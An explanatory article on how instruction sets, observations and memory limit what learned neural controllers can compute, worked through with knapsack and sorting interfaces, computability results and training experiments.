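# Action interfaces for learned controllers: how an instruction set limits what a neural policy can do

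## What is an action interface?

An action interface is the fixed set of rules through which a neural network acts on anything outside itself. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. By itself, the function only turns numbers into other numbers. To add two long numbers, turn a camera or query a database, it needs a second program, written by people in ordinary code, that turns its output into an action. The network picks one instruction from a fixed list, such as "move the pointer left" or "write a 7", and the program carries it out.

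An action interface has three parts: the instruction set (the complete list of instructions a controller may issue), the observations the controller receives, and the rules by which instructions take effect. The controller is the network that chooses the instructions, and the environment is the program or physical machine that carries them out. Before each choice, the environment sends the controller an observation, which often omits most of the environment's state. The policy is the rule, learned in training and stored in the network's weights, that determines which instruction follows each observation, or how probable each instruction is.

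### The control loop

In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) write the arrangement as a = f(s), where s is the observation, f the controller and a the instruction it returns. The environment computes s from its current state, the controller computes a from s, and the environment applies the fixed effect of a, which changes its state. This repeats until a stopping rule ends the run.

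Reversing a string is about the smallest task that shows every step. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) gave a controller an input tape with a movable reading head and an output tape that it could only fill forwards. Suppose the input tape holds C, A, T and an end marker, with the head on C. The observation is the symbol under the head (in their system, a small window around it) plus the previous instructions. The controller returns "move right, write nothing", the environment shifts the head, and the next observation includes A. This repeats until the head reaches the end marker. A correct controller then moves left, writing T, A and C as it reads them.

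A controller with no memory of its own needs the previous instruction in its observation to reverse strings reliably. The head passes the A twice, on the way out and on the way back, and the right instruction is different each time. Without the previous instruction, the two observations would be the same, and the controller would give the same answer to both, however much it was trained. Li and colleagues met the same problem with quicksort, a standard sorting method. They had to add the previous instruction to the observation so that the controller could tell apart moments that called for different instructions.

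### The parts of an interface

Designers usually keep the observation small. If it holds the whole input, each step takes more computation as the input grows, and Li and colleagues found that a controller trained this way tends to fail on input sizes absent from its training. They prefer an observation of constant size, comparable to the handful of registers in a processor. In *Neural Random-Access Machines*, Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015) restrict the observation further, giving the controller only one number from each memory register, the probability that the register holds zero. One reason was to force the network to use the available operations, because with fuller information it might work on the problem directly instead.

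Each instruction has a type and, usually, arguments that specify where or how it applies. An argument may be a yes-or-no value, an integer from a fixed range, or a pointer to one item in a collection of varying size. Ordinary code carries out the instruction. In one of Li and colleagues' interfaces, MoveVar(i, +1) raises the i-th index variable by one unless it is already at the end of the list, so the controller cannot move it past the end however often it issues the instruction.

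Some interfaces also let the controller call functions, which requires the environment to keep a call stack, a record of unfinished calls. When Li and colleagues' controller issues a call, the environment saves the current variables, the current function's number, the previous instruction and the name of the variable that will receive the result, then switches to the new function. When that function returns, the environment restores what it saved and assigns the result to the named variable. The controller stores none of this, and can detect that it has entered a function only because the function number in its observation has changed or the "previous instruction" slot has become empty.

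Either the environment or the controller can decide when a run ends. In Li and colleagues' sorting tasks, the environment counts how many neighbouring pairs are in order and ends the run when all of them are; the controller has no instruction for stopping. In their search task, the controller ends the run by reporting "found" or "not found". In Kurach and colleagues' model, the network outputs a stopping score at every step, and a hard limit on the number of steps ends any run the network hasn't already stopped.

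The network's architecture and training reward affect what a controller does, but they are not part of the interface. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) kept the interface constant and changed the controller. A plain feed-forward network, with no memory between steps, reversed strings perfectly at lengths far beyond those in its training. It failed completely at addition because it could not store the carry. Larger networks with internal memory had trouble reversing long strings. After training on strings of ten symbols or fewer, they had in effect learned to turn round after about ten steps, and on longer strings their choice of direction became less certain.

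The policy is trained to increase a score called the reward. Subtracting a small penalty at each step, as Li and colleagues do, pushes training towards faster policies but does not add to the list of instructions.

### Choosing an instruction piece by piece

A network's natural output is a row of numbers, which it can convert into probabilities over a fixed set of options. An instruction with arguments has more structure than that. Li and colleagues therefore split the choice into stages:

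p(a | s) = p(type | s) × p(arg1 | type, s) × p(arg2 | arg1, type, s) × …

The controller first picks a type, then the first argument given that type, then the second argument given both. If it assigns probability 0.8 to MoveVar, then 0.5 to variable 2, then 0.9 to "+1", the instruction MoveVar(2, +1) has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

In the quicksort interface, a function call names one of two functions and then five variables, each out of four, which makes 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 different calls. A flat list would need an output for each call, while choosing piece by piece needs only 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 outputs. Conditioning each argument on the earlier ones also keeps the pieces consistent. If swapping items 1 and 2 and swapping items 3 and 4 are equally good, a network that picked the two arguments independently would swap 1 and 4 a quarter of the time.

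### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, a teacher (often a hand-written algorithm) works through many examples and records the observation and instruction at each step in a trace. Training then adjusts the controller's weights to make the teacher's instructions as probable as possible, by minimising −Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ). A controller trained only this way can at best match its teacher.

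Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The controller tries instructions, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. This can produce policies better than any known algorithm, but the controller gets very little feedback when runs are long and rewards are rare. Li and colleagues got their best sorting results by adding an imitation term with a small weight to the reinforcement objective.

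### Soft instructions and discrete ones

The idea of a network operating a device through a short list of operations goes back at least to the early 1990s. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) describes a network designed to recognise patterns such as balanced parentheses, which require more than a fixed amount of memory. The network uses an external stack, in which only the top item is accessible, through three operations: push an item on, pop one off, or do nothing (no-op).

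Training was difficult because an ordinary push is discrete, meaning that it takes effect either whole or not at all. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in whichever direction lowers the error, so it needs a small change in the weights to cause a small change in the outcome. Sun and colleagues therefore made the stack continuous. An output of 0.6 pushed six tenths of a symbol, and a reading took in the top slice of the stack, perhaps 0.4 of an "a" and 0.6 of a "b". Instructions of this kind are called differentiable, or soft. After training, Sun and colleagues rounded the soft machine to an ordinary discrete one, which recognised strings of any length correctly.

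Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, applied the soft approach to a whole memory. Their controller reads a weighted average over all memory locations, with most of the weight on a few, and spreads its writes across locations in the same way. They trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 items, then tested it on a sequence of 120. The copy was nearly right, but the machine duplicated one item, which shifted everything after it. Ma and Principe (2018), in *A Taxonomy for Neural Memory Networks*, showed that a soft stack is a special case of this kind of memory in which the controller can read and write only at the top.

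Small errors of this sort add up over a long run. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, trained networks with soft stacks on counting patterns. The hardest pattern was a string of a's, then b's, then as many c's as a's and b's combined. Their network handled 43.3% of the tested lengths, and 100% when they rounded its pushes and pops to whole operations at test time and changed nothing else.

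Soft access is also slow, because every read touches every location. Kurach and colleagues estimated that one read from a memory of M cells takes on the order of M² operations, since each cell holds a probability for each possible value. They too switched to a discrete version after training. Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that many tools we might want a network to use, such as search engines and databases, have only discrete interfaces, where a query is either sent or not.

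Researchers turned to soft instructions because discrete ones were very hard to train. Zaremba and Sutskever used Reinforce, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, for the tape movements, and their controllers either solved a task within 20,000 updates or never did. Without a curriculum of gradually longer examples, the controllers handled only strings of about five symbols, and they did not learn sorting or long addition. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same all-or-nothing pattern. Zaremba and colleagues had more success with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each instruction, but only after several modifications. The standard version failed on most of their tasks.

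However, soft models were also hard to train. Kant (2018) judged in the survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* that gradient-based learning becomes prohibitively hard unless the model relies on some fixed, discrete operations.

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) avoids the search for good instruction sequences by training a network on full execution traces. The network learns a library of subprograms that call one another. For example, ADD calls ADD1, which adds a single column of digits, and ADD1 calls CARRY. Every chain of calls ends in ACT, the only program that acts directly on the environment. Its arguments specify the move, such as shifting a pointer or writing a digit. When the network's estimated probability that a subprogram has finished exceeds 0.5, control returns to the caller through a call stack.

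After training on sums of up to 20 digits, the system added numbers of up to 3,000 digits without error. Its bubble sort, also trained up to length 20, broke down at around 60 items, when the pointers began to move the wrong number of steps. A later version with recursive calls made proofs of correctness possible. The subprograms are named, learned behaviors rather than new instructions, so however many the network acquires, it can still act on the scratch pad only in the ways ACT permits.

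Li and colleagues kept the function calls but moved the memory out of the network. Variables, stack and data live in the environment, and only discrete instructions change them, so the network has no blurred internal state where errors could build up over the millions of steps that some of their sorting runs take. Combining traces from a teacher with reinforcement learning removed much of the training difficulty that had held back earlier discrete systems.

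### Who writes which part

Zaremba and Sutskever call the controller "the only part of the system which learns". The designer writes the interface in ordinary code, which a competent programmer can inspect before training starts. The policy is a set of numbers that exists only after training and is hard to read. This difference is why the subject interests people who want to oversee AI systems. Li and colleagues' interface for the knapsack problem (choosing valuable items for a bag with a weight limit) has five instructions, and training cannot add more.

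This is useful partly because the actions are discrete. A soft controller can issue 0.6 of a push and 0.4 of a pop at once. That blend is not on the designer's list, and a reviewer who has checked push and pop separately has not checked the blend.

A controller can choose badly even when it uses only instructions on the list, as the networks that failed on long strings did. A short list can also allow a wide range of actions. One interface Zaremba and Sutskever had in mind was a search engine, where a single instruction, "send this query", takes any text as its argument.

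## Which behaviours does an instruction set allow?

The list of instructions limits what a controller can do at every step. The observation also limits it, because a controller cannot respond to a difference it does not observe. Li and colleagues' knapsack interface is small enough to show both limits in full.

In the knapsack problem, each of the n items has a weight and a value, and the bag has a weight limit W. Li and colleagues draw weights and values at random between 0 and 1 and set W to half the total weight.

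### The knapsack interface, step by step

The environment keeps an index i, which points at one item, together with the list of items in the bag, their total weight and value, and the best value found so far. The controller has five instructions:

- Put() places item i in the bag.
- Pop() takes item i out again.
- MoveVar(+1) and MoveVar(−1) move the index one item forwards or back.
- Knapsack() opens a new call of the same function, which starts from wherever the index now points.
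- Return() closes the current call and resumes the one that opened it.

MoveVar comes in two versions, so the controller really chooses among six instructions. Its observation consists of the previous instruction (blank at the start of a call) and seven features:

- whether the index is before, at or beyond the first item
- whether the index is before, at or beyond the end of the list
- whether item i is in the bag
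- whether the bag is within the weight limit
- whether the bag plus everything still undecided would beat the best value so far
- whether everything still undecided would fit
- whether the lightest undecided item would fit.

No feature gives the weight or value of a single item. The policy therefore cannot follow a rule such as "put the item in if its value per unit of weight is above average", because it cannot distinguish a good item from a poor one when all seven tests give the same results for both.

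Li and colleagues wrote a teacher for this interface by hand. It performs a depth-first search, following one line of choices to the end before backing up to try the next, and needs only eight rules. At the start of a call, it returns if no items are left or the bag is too heavy, and otherwise issues Put. It follows Put with MoveVar(+1), and MoveVar(+1) with Knapsack. When that call returns, it issues MoveVar(−1), then Pop if item i is in the bag or Return if it is not. After Pop it issues MoveVar(+1), which leads to a second call, this time without the item.

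Take two items, A with weight 0.4 and B with weight 0.6, so that W is 0.5. The full run looks like this:

| Steps | Item under decision | Instructions | Bag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | Put, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack | A |
| 4–6 | B | Put, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack | A, B |
| 7 | none left | Return | A, B |
| 8–11 | B | MoveVar(−1), Pop, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack | A |
| 12 | none left | Return | A |
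| 13–14 | B | MoveVar(−1), Return | A |
| 15–18 | A | MoveVar(−1), Pop, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack | empty |
| 19–21 | B | Put, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack | B |
| 22 | none left | Return | B |
| 23–26 | B | MoveVar(−1), Pop, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack | empty |
| 27 | none left | Return | empty |
| 28–29 | B | MoveVar(−1), Return | empty |
| 30–31 | A | MoveVar(−1), Return | empty |

The run visits all four possible bags and takes 31 instructions. Each call with an item left to decide uses nine instructions of its own and makes two further calls, while a call with no items left uses one instruction. The total for n items, T(n), therefore follows T(0) = 1 and T(n) = 9 + 2T(n−1), so T(n) = 10·2ⁿ − 9. Ten items take 10,231 instructions and twenty take more than ten million. Li and colleagues trained on four to eight items with a budget of 200 steps, which is enough for the complete search on four items (151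 steps) but not on five (311).

These totals assume that the teacher never ends a branch early. If A is the heavier item, it exceeds the limit by itself. The call at step 4 then returns at once, and the run takes 21 instructions.

The teacher does not use several of the features. A controller could also return at the start of a call whenever the lightest undecided item would not fit. With A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, it would then find the same best bag in 11 instructions. The interface allows this better search as well as the teacher's, and Li and colleagues included the extra features so that training could find such improvements.

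### Policies as tables

A controller that has no memory of its own and always issues its most probable instruction is equivalent to a table that assigns one instruction to each observation. Any instruction can be assigned to any observation, so |A| instructions and |S| distinct observations allow |A|^|S| different policies. For example, two instructions and three observations allow 2³ = 8 policies.

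For the knapsack interface, the two features about the index have three values each, the other five have two each, and the previous instruction has seven (six instructions or blank), so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2⁵ × 7 = 2,016 observations. Some of these are impossible, since an index cannot be both before the first item and beyond the last. Excluding such contradictions about the index lowers the bound to 1,120.

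Anyone who has the trained network can write out even a 2,016-row table by feeding the network each observation once and recording the instruction it returns. At fifty rows to a page, the table fills about forty pages. Two networks with the same table behave identically on every knapsack problem, even if their weights differ. If the controller samples instructions from its probabilities, each row holds six probabilities instead of one instruction, but the number of rows stays the same.

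The number of possible tables is still enormous. With six instructions and 2,016 rows it is 6^2,016, a number with 1,569 digits.

Li and colleagues did the same kind of count for the sorting interface that allows swaps only between neighbouring items. This interface has four index variables and 28 instructions: 4 that swap neighbouring items, 8 that move an index and 16 that copy one index to another. Each observation contains the results of comparing every pair of indices, the items they point to, and each of those items with its neighbours. The researchers counted 3.48 × 10¹⁰ possible observations and 28^(3.48×10¹⁰) possible policies, a number with about 50 billion digits.

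The comparisons are not independent, so the estimate is too high. If the first index is left of the second and the second is left of the third, the first must be left of the third. Four indices can stand in only 75 orders, including ties, whereas the estimate allows 3⁶ = 729. The same holds for the four items they point to. Correcting for both leaves at most about 370 million possible observations. An ordinary computer can store a table with that many rows, but it is too long for a person to read. In the quicksort interface, the observation also includes the function number and the previous instruction, which can be any of 2,096, so the same method gives around two trillion rows.

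Many of these tables describe the same behaviour because they differ only in rows that never come up. A more serious limitation is that someone who has the whole table may still be unable to work out where it leads over a long run. *Multi-Head Finite Automata* (Holzer, Kutrib and Malcher, 2009) surveys machines that read a fixed input through several movable pointers. No general procedure can determine whether such a machine accepts any input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs. This is because a machine with two pointers can check a written record of another computer's run, using one pointer to read each line and the other to confirm that the next line follows from it. Such a machine can be built to accept an input exactly when the other computer finishes, which no program can decide in general. Holzer and colleagues note that the question stays undecidable even for pointer machines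 with a single internal state, which are exactly controllers without memory. If input length is capped, a checker can in principle settle the question by running every input.

### What merged observations rule out

As with string reversal, a deterministic controller without memory must choose the same instruction whenever it receives the same observation. In the knapsack run, steps 2 and 16 produce the same observation except for the previous instruction. At both steps, the index points to A, the bag holds only A, and the best value so far is the value of A. All seven features match, but the correct instruction is MoveVar(+1) at step 2 and Pop at step 16.

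The observations at steps 2 and 16 differ only in the previous instruction, which is Put before step 2 and MoveVar(−1) before step 16. If a designer removed the previous instruction from the observation, the controller could no longer carry out this depth-first search, even though it would still have all the same instructions. The search needs MoveVar(+1) at step 2 and Pop at step 16. A controller that issued MoveVar(+1) both times would leave A in the bag at step 16, and one that issued Pop both times would remove A right after putting it in. Giving the controller some memory would solve the problem. Choosing randomly between the two instructions would sometimes work, but would also produce many wrong moves.

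Merging also helps a controller apply what it learns about a row on small problems to large ones, because the same 2,016 rows cover a problem with two items and one with 640. If the observation includes the whole input instead, a list of ten different numbers needs a separate row for each of its 3,628,800 possible orders, and a list of thirty shares no rows with a list of twenty. A network may still guess well on rows it wasn't trained on, but the interface doesn't guarantee it.

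### How memory sets computing power

These controllers have no memory, so any information needed later in a run has to be stored in the environment. The controller observes only the symbols under the pointers and the symbol on top of the stack, if there is one. Since the 1950s, theorists have worked out what a simple controller can compute with different kinds of memory. Their results concern yes-or-no questions about an input, such as "is this string a palindrome?", where one fixed controller must answer correctly for inputs of every length, with no limit on time.

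The condition on observations matters in practice because the environment's code can do part of the computation. Suppose the knapsack environment had an eighth feature, "item i belongs to the best possible selection". A trivial controller could then solve the problem in a single pass, because the code that produces the feature would already have done the hard computation.

| Memory | Questions it can settle | Example |
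|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of internal states, one read-only pointer | Regular languages | Is the number of 1s even? |
| The same, with a forward-only pointer and a stack | Context-free languages | Do round and square brackets match? |
| Fixed number of states, several read-only pointers that move both ways | Logarithmic space | Is the string a palindrome? |
| The same, with a stack | Polynomial time | What does a circuit of AND and OR gates output? |
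| Fixed number of states, unlimited writable tape or grid | Anything computable | What does a given program output? |

**Finite control alone.** A controller with a fixed number of internal states is called a finite-state machine. It needs only two states to track whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s. It cannot recognise palindromes of every length, because halfway through a string of n binary digits it would have to remember which of 2^(n/2) possible first halves it had read, and for long strings that exceeds any fixed number of states. Aubert (2015) notes in *An in-between "implicit" and "explicit" complexity* that letting the single pointer move backwards does not enable the machine to recognise any more languages (sets of strings).

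A finite-state machine with enough states can solve any task on inputs up to some maximum length, because it can store every answer. Good results on short inputs therefore do not show that a controller has found a general method.

**Several read-only pointers.** A controller with two pointers can recognise palindromes by starting one at each end of the string and comparing symbols as the pointers move in opposite directions. Forward-only pointers cannot recognise palindromes, however many there are. A position in a list of n items takes about log₂ n bits to store, so a fixed number of pointers stores only a multiple of log n bits. Holzer and colleagues report that deterministic machines with any fixed number of two-way pointers decide exactly the same questions as ordinary computers limited to logarithmic space. Each additional pointer lets the machine decide more questions.

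There is also a limit on how long these machines can run and still finish. Four pointers on a list of 1,000 items have about a trillion combinations of positions. A deterministic run that repeats a combination in the same internal state loops forever, so a run that finishes takes at most about a trillion steps multiplied by the number of internal states. The search interface in Li and colleagues belongs in this class because its instructions only move indices over a list that never changes.

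**Pointers and a stack.** A stack adds memory of unlimited depth, but only the top is accessible. With one forward-only pointer, it is enough for nested structures such as matching brackets. (Aubert's table gives this class for a pointer that moves both ways, which understates the machine: it could compare the a's with the b's on one pass and the b's with the c's on a second, and so check for equal numbers of all three, which is not a context-free task.)

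With several two-way pointers and a stack, the machine can answer exactly the questions that an ordinary computer can answer in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. This holds even though the machine itself may run for exponential time. Aubert credits the proof to Cook's *Characterizations of pushdown machines in terms of time-bounded computers* (1971). *Cons-free Programs and Complexity Classes between LOGSPACE and PTIME* (Jones, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of exponential running time, a function that calls itself on the rest of a list and, if the answer is "true", makes the same call again. The number of calls doubles with every extra item, although the answer is always "true".

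An ordinary computer avoids the repetition by recording the result of each call and looking it up the next time. This technique, called memoisation, works because a call can depend only on the pointers' positions, which have only polynomially many arrangements. *Simulation of Two-Way Pushdown Automata Revisited* (Glück, 2013) describes the one-pointer case, in which a computer can find in linear time an answer that the machine itself may need exponential time to reach. Donald Knuth used this insight to find a fast way to search text for a pattern.

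The knapsack search also makes two recursive calls per item, but the same shortcut of storing each result by index fails. Put and Pop change the list of items in the bag, so a call's outcome depends on the bag's contents as well as the index. By the twentieth item there may be half a million different bags, with different weights, and a result stored for one may not hold for another. Cook's theorem covers only machines with read-only data, so it does not apply to this search. It does not apply to the sorting interfaces either, because each swap changes the list, and the order of the list can then serve as memory.

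A machine with an unlimited writable tape can be Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time. Aubert explains that two stacks can replace the tape, with one holding everything to the left of the reading head and the other everything to the right.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study a simple controller on an unlimited grid. At each step, it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves one cell in any of four directions. They prove that a small network can exactly copy any finite-state controller for this grid, so the network and grid together are Turing-complete. Their basic network needs one dimension per state of the original controller and works at finite numerical precision. A variant that represents states as probabilities needs an extra dimension and either exact arithmetic or a step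 that rounds probabilities near 0 or 1 to exactly those values.

A controller with no internal states can simulate a Turing machine if it can write to its environment. Viriyasuthee (2026) proves this in *Computability of Agentic Systems* for an agent that views only one node of a graph and a few of its neighbours at a time. In the proof, nodes store the tape symbols, and the agent writes the machine's current state beside a symbol, where it will read that state on the next step.

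A small change to one of an instruction's rules can have the same effect as adding a tape, even if the instruction's name and arguments stay the same. In sorting, MoveVar stops at the ends of the list, so an index on a list of n items has only n possible values. If two such variables could grow without limit, and the controller could observe when each reached zero, they would work like the counters of a counter machine. Two counters are enough to carry out any computation, though very slowly.

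No physical machine is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite. *An All-Optical General-Purpose CPU and Optical Computer Architecture* (2024) uses the term in the usual way, for devices that would be Turing-complete if their memory were unlimited.

### What training found at each level

These theorems concern the best possible policy, which training may not find. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested how closely trained networks matched the theory. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols. They then tested the models on lengths from 41 to 500 to measure length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. They counted a task as solved if the best of ten training runs got at least 90% of symbols right.

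| Network | Finite-state tasks solved (of 4) | Stack tasks solved (of 4) | Tape tasks solved (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three networks differ mainly in their external memory, and their results match the theory well. On string reversal, the plain network scored 62%, where guessing gives 50%, and both networks with external memory scored 100%. The stack network had learned the textbook method for reversal, which is to push every symbol and then pop them all. On duplicating a string, the stack barely helped (53%), while the tape network again scored 100%.

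The LSTM, a recurrent network with more elaborate internal memory, solved one tape-level task because it can count. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, did worst. In the main experiments it had to answer without writing down intermediate steps, so its scores are a poor guide to language models that write out those steps.

The tape network failed at binary multiplication and square roots. Delétang and colleagues point out that multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, more than these networks had. An interface that allows only a fixed number of operations per input symbol limits time as well as memory. They also caution that a failure shows only that their training did not find suitable weights, which may still exist.

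A network that has a stack may not use it as a stack. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) found in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* that networks could learn the intended push-and-pop methods on simple tasks. But the stack made training harder, and networks that also had an LSTM's internal memory tended to rely on that memory instead. More complex networks often used the stack as general-purpose memory and reached only approximate solutions.

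Both sets of experiments used soft memory and trained on inputs and correct outputs. Papazov and colleagues instead built controllers that issue discrete instructions, and trained them on traces of a hand-written expert. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, the controllers added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The same approach produced a controller that can run other programs. Much of the failure to generalise in 2022 therefore came from how researchers trained the networks and connected them to memory.

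### Fewer instructions, same power

Since memory matters so much, the number of instructions is a poor measure of what an interface allows. *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (Mazonka and Kolodin, 2011) describes a computer built around a single instruction, Subleq, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The instruction has three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number in cell A from the number in cell B and stores the result in B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to C. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction.

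Every other operation combines several instructions. Copying a number from A to B takes four: clear a spare cell Z, clear B, subtract A from Z to get −A, and subtract Z from B to get A. A function call takes nine instructions to save the return address and enter the function, five to return and one to tidy up. Mazonka and Kolodin wrote a compiler that translates a simple version of C into Subleq, and fitted 28 Subleq processors on a chip that cost about $30.

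*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) proves that a slightly restricted version of Subleq is Turing-complete. The proof starts from a machine already known to be universal, which has only two instructions. The first adds one to a register, and a single Subleq instruction replaces it. The second subtracts one from a register, or jumps if the register is zero, and five Subleq instructions replace it.

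The single instruction reads two cells, subtracts, writes, compares and jumps. *Bit Copying* (2009), which looks for a language with an even simpler instruction, points out how much this one does. Each of Mazonka and Kolodin's processors had 512 memory cells, so there are 512³, or about 134 million, ways to fill in the instruction's three addresses. The five knapsack instructions give only six choices in all. To judge how much an interface permits, a reviewer should count instructions together with their arguments and check what they can write to.

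The read-only language that Jones and colleagues study has tests, conditions, functions with any number of arguments and unrestricted recursion, but it is not Turing-complete because it has no instruction that builds new data. Adding more ways to inspect the input would make programs shorter without changing this, while adding a single instruction that attaches an item to the front of a list would make the language Turing-complete.

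### Derived instructions and new primitives

Designers often add an instruction that bundles several existing ones. In the knapsack run, the sequence MoveVar(−1), Pop, MoveVar(+1), Knapsack occurs three times, each time to continue the search without the current item. If the environment offered this sequence as one instruction, Skip, each call with an item to decide would take six instructions instead of nine, and the two-item search would take 22 instead of 31. The controller would still visit the same four bags, and replacing each Skip with its four parts would give an ordinary run of the original interface.

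Adding Skip would also affect learning. A controller choosing uniformly at random among six instructions has one chance in 1,296 of producing that sequence of four. With Skip as a seventh instruction, it would have one chance in seven of picking Skip. But every other instruction would become slightly less likely, and the table would grow from 2,016 to 2,304 rows because "previous instruction" would have an extra value.

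Adding an instruction can greatly reduce the number of steps a task takes. Swapping two list items that stand d places apart takes 2d − 1 swaps of neighbours, so a controller limited to neighbouring swaps cannot sort long lists quickly. The search interface of Li and colleagues includes AssignMid, which moves an index to the midpoint between two others in one step. Without it, a controller could find the midpoint by moving two indices towards each other until they meet, but the first midpoint in a list of 1,000 items would take about 1,000 moves, and binary search would lose its advantage over checking each item in turn.

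Adding a derived instruction leaves the range of reachable results unchanged only if the controller could already carry out the longer version itself, which requires keeping track of its place in the sequence. It can do this for Skip, because the previous instruction always identifies the current step. It may not be able to for AssignMid. In the scripted binary search, the controller already takes MoveVar(i, +1) as the previous instruction to mean that the search should continue in the upper half. If a midpoint routine used the same instruction, the controller could not distinguish the two situations unless something else in the observation differed, such as the position of the spare fourth index. A derived instruction can therefore let a controller without memory do something it could not do with the separate instructions, because the environment keeps track of the place in the sequence.

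A primitive is an instruction whose effect can't be reproduced by any sequence of existing instructions. The function call is a primitive because it comes with a call stack, although the functions a controller learns to call are derived from other instructions. How much the stack adds depends on what the program still has to do after a call returns. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a program that checks whether a list has an even number of items. One version calls itself on the rest of the list and reverses the answer when the call returns, so the environment must store every unfinished call. Another version passes the running answer as an argument and has nothing left to do after the call, so each call can overwrite the last. A read-only program that makes only calls of this second kind uses at most logarithmic space.

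The stack lets read-only pointer machines solve new problems if and only if logarithmic space differs from polynomial time, a question that Jones and colleagues described as still open in 2020. A new primitive may thus make some programs far easier to write even when it is unknown whether it allows more problems to be solved.

In other cases the effect is obvious. None of the five knapsack instructions changes the weight limit W, so no policy can change it, whatever its table contains and however long it runs. Adding an instruction that raised W slightly would let a policy reach new states, including some in which the "best" selection exceeds the original limit.

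## What changed in experiments when the interface changed?

Li and colleagues trained controllers to sort lists through three successive interfaces. The first controller failed on lists longer than those it was trained on. The second sorted every test list but was slow, and the third was much faster. A short proof shows that the difference in speed follows from the instructions. The difference in reliability is harder to explain, because the researchers changed the observation, the instructions and the network at once.

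### Three interfaces for sorting

The first interface had a single instruction, Swap(i, j), which exchanges any two items. For every pair of items in the list, the observation gave which came first and which was larger. Because this observation grows with the list, Li and colleagues used a graph neural network, which handles inputs of any size by passing messages between linked points, in this case one per item. The controller imitated a teacher that put the smallest item in first place, then the second smallest in second place, and so on.

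Li and colleagues trained the controller on lists of 10 to 20 items, then tested it on 100 random lists of each test size, allowing n² instructions for a list of n items. It sorted every list of 10 or 20 items, 33% of those with 30 and none with 40. It also failed on 28% of lists with five items, which were shorter than any in training.

At 30 items, the average run took 611 instructions. The failed runs reached the limit of 900 without finishing, so the successful ones averaged only about 25, close to the teacher's average of about 26.

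The second interface has four index variables and 28 instructions, and it can change the list only by swapping an item with the next one (SwapWithNext). Its observation always has 68 numbers, so an ordinary feed-forward network can process it. After training on the same range of sizes, this controller sorted every test list, including lists of 1,000 items.

The third interface adds function calls and returns, and a Swap instruction that exchanges the items at any two of the four indices. The observation also gains the current function's number and the previous instruction. These additions are enough for quicksort, which picks one item, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side. The call stack stores which parts of the list still need sorting. A controller trained to imitate quicksort matched it at every size.

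The number of instructions is a fair measure of computation only for the second and third interfaces. With the first, which showed the network the whole list, sorting 20 items took 16.6 instructions on average, far fewer than with either of the others. But the network had to process every pair of items before each instruction, so the total computation for a list of n items grows as n³.

### Why neighbouring swaps are slow

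An inversion is a pair of items in the wrong order. The list 3, 1, 2 has two inversions, because 3 comes before both 1 and 2. A sorted list has none. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so each SwapWithNext removes at most one inversion. To sort a list using only SwapWithNext, a controller needs at least as many swaps as the list has inversions.

In a randomly ordered list, each pair is in the wrong order with probability ½. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the average number of inversions is

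n(n−1)/2 × ½ = n(n−1)/4.

A controller that can swap only adjacent items needs 249,750 swaps on average to sort 1,000 randomly ordered items. This holds for any network and training method, even if the controller sees the whole list. Function calls wouldn't reduce the number of swaps unless the controller also had an instruction that swaps distant items.

The average numbers of instructions in Li and colleagues' tests fit this bound:

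| Interface and policy | 20 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring swaps: bubble sort (hand-written) | 294 | 750,519 |
| Neighbouring swaps: insertion sort (hand-written) | 209 | 501,052 |
| Neighbouring swaps: reinforcement learning alone | 252 | 748,785 |
| Neighbouring swaps: reinforcement learning plus imitation | 191 | 500,057 |
| Functions and Swap: quicksort (hand-written) | 242 | 27,634 |
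| Functions and Swap: reinforcement learning alone | 221 | 502,036 |
| Functions and Swap: reinforcement learning plus imitation | 224 | 25,635 |

The best controller limited to neighbouring swaps used about twice the minimum number of instructions that such swaps require, making roughly one index move for every swap. The best controller with functions used about a tenth of that minimum, so no amount of training could have made a controller with the earlier interface match it. Going from 500 to 1,000 items multiplied the first controller's instruction count by 4.0 and the second's by 2.2, as expected for n² and n log n growth respectively.

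With functions available, a controller trained by reinforcement learning alone still used 502,036 instructions, slightly more than insertion sort. The controller had everything it needed for a fast method, but training didn't find one. To train controllers without a teacher, Li and colleagues had to add a reward for each neighbouring pair put in order. They found that this reward helped controllers learn to sort sooner but also made them more likely to settle on a slow method. None of the controllers that beat quicksort were trained with it.

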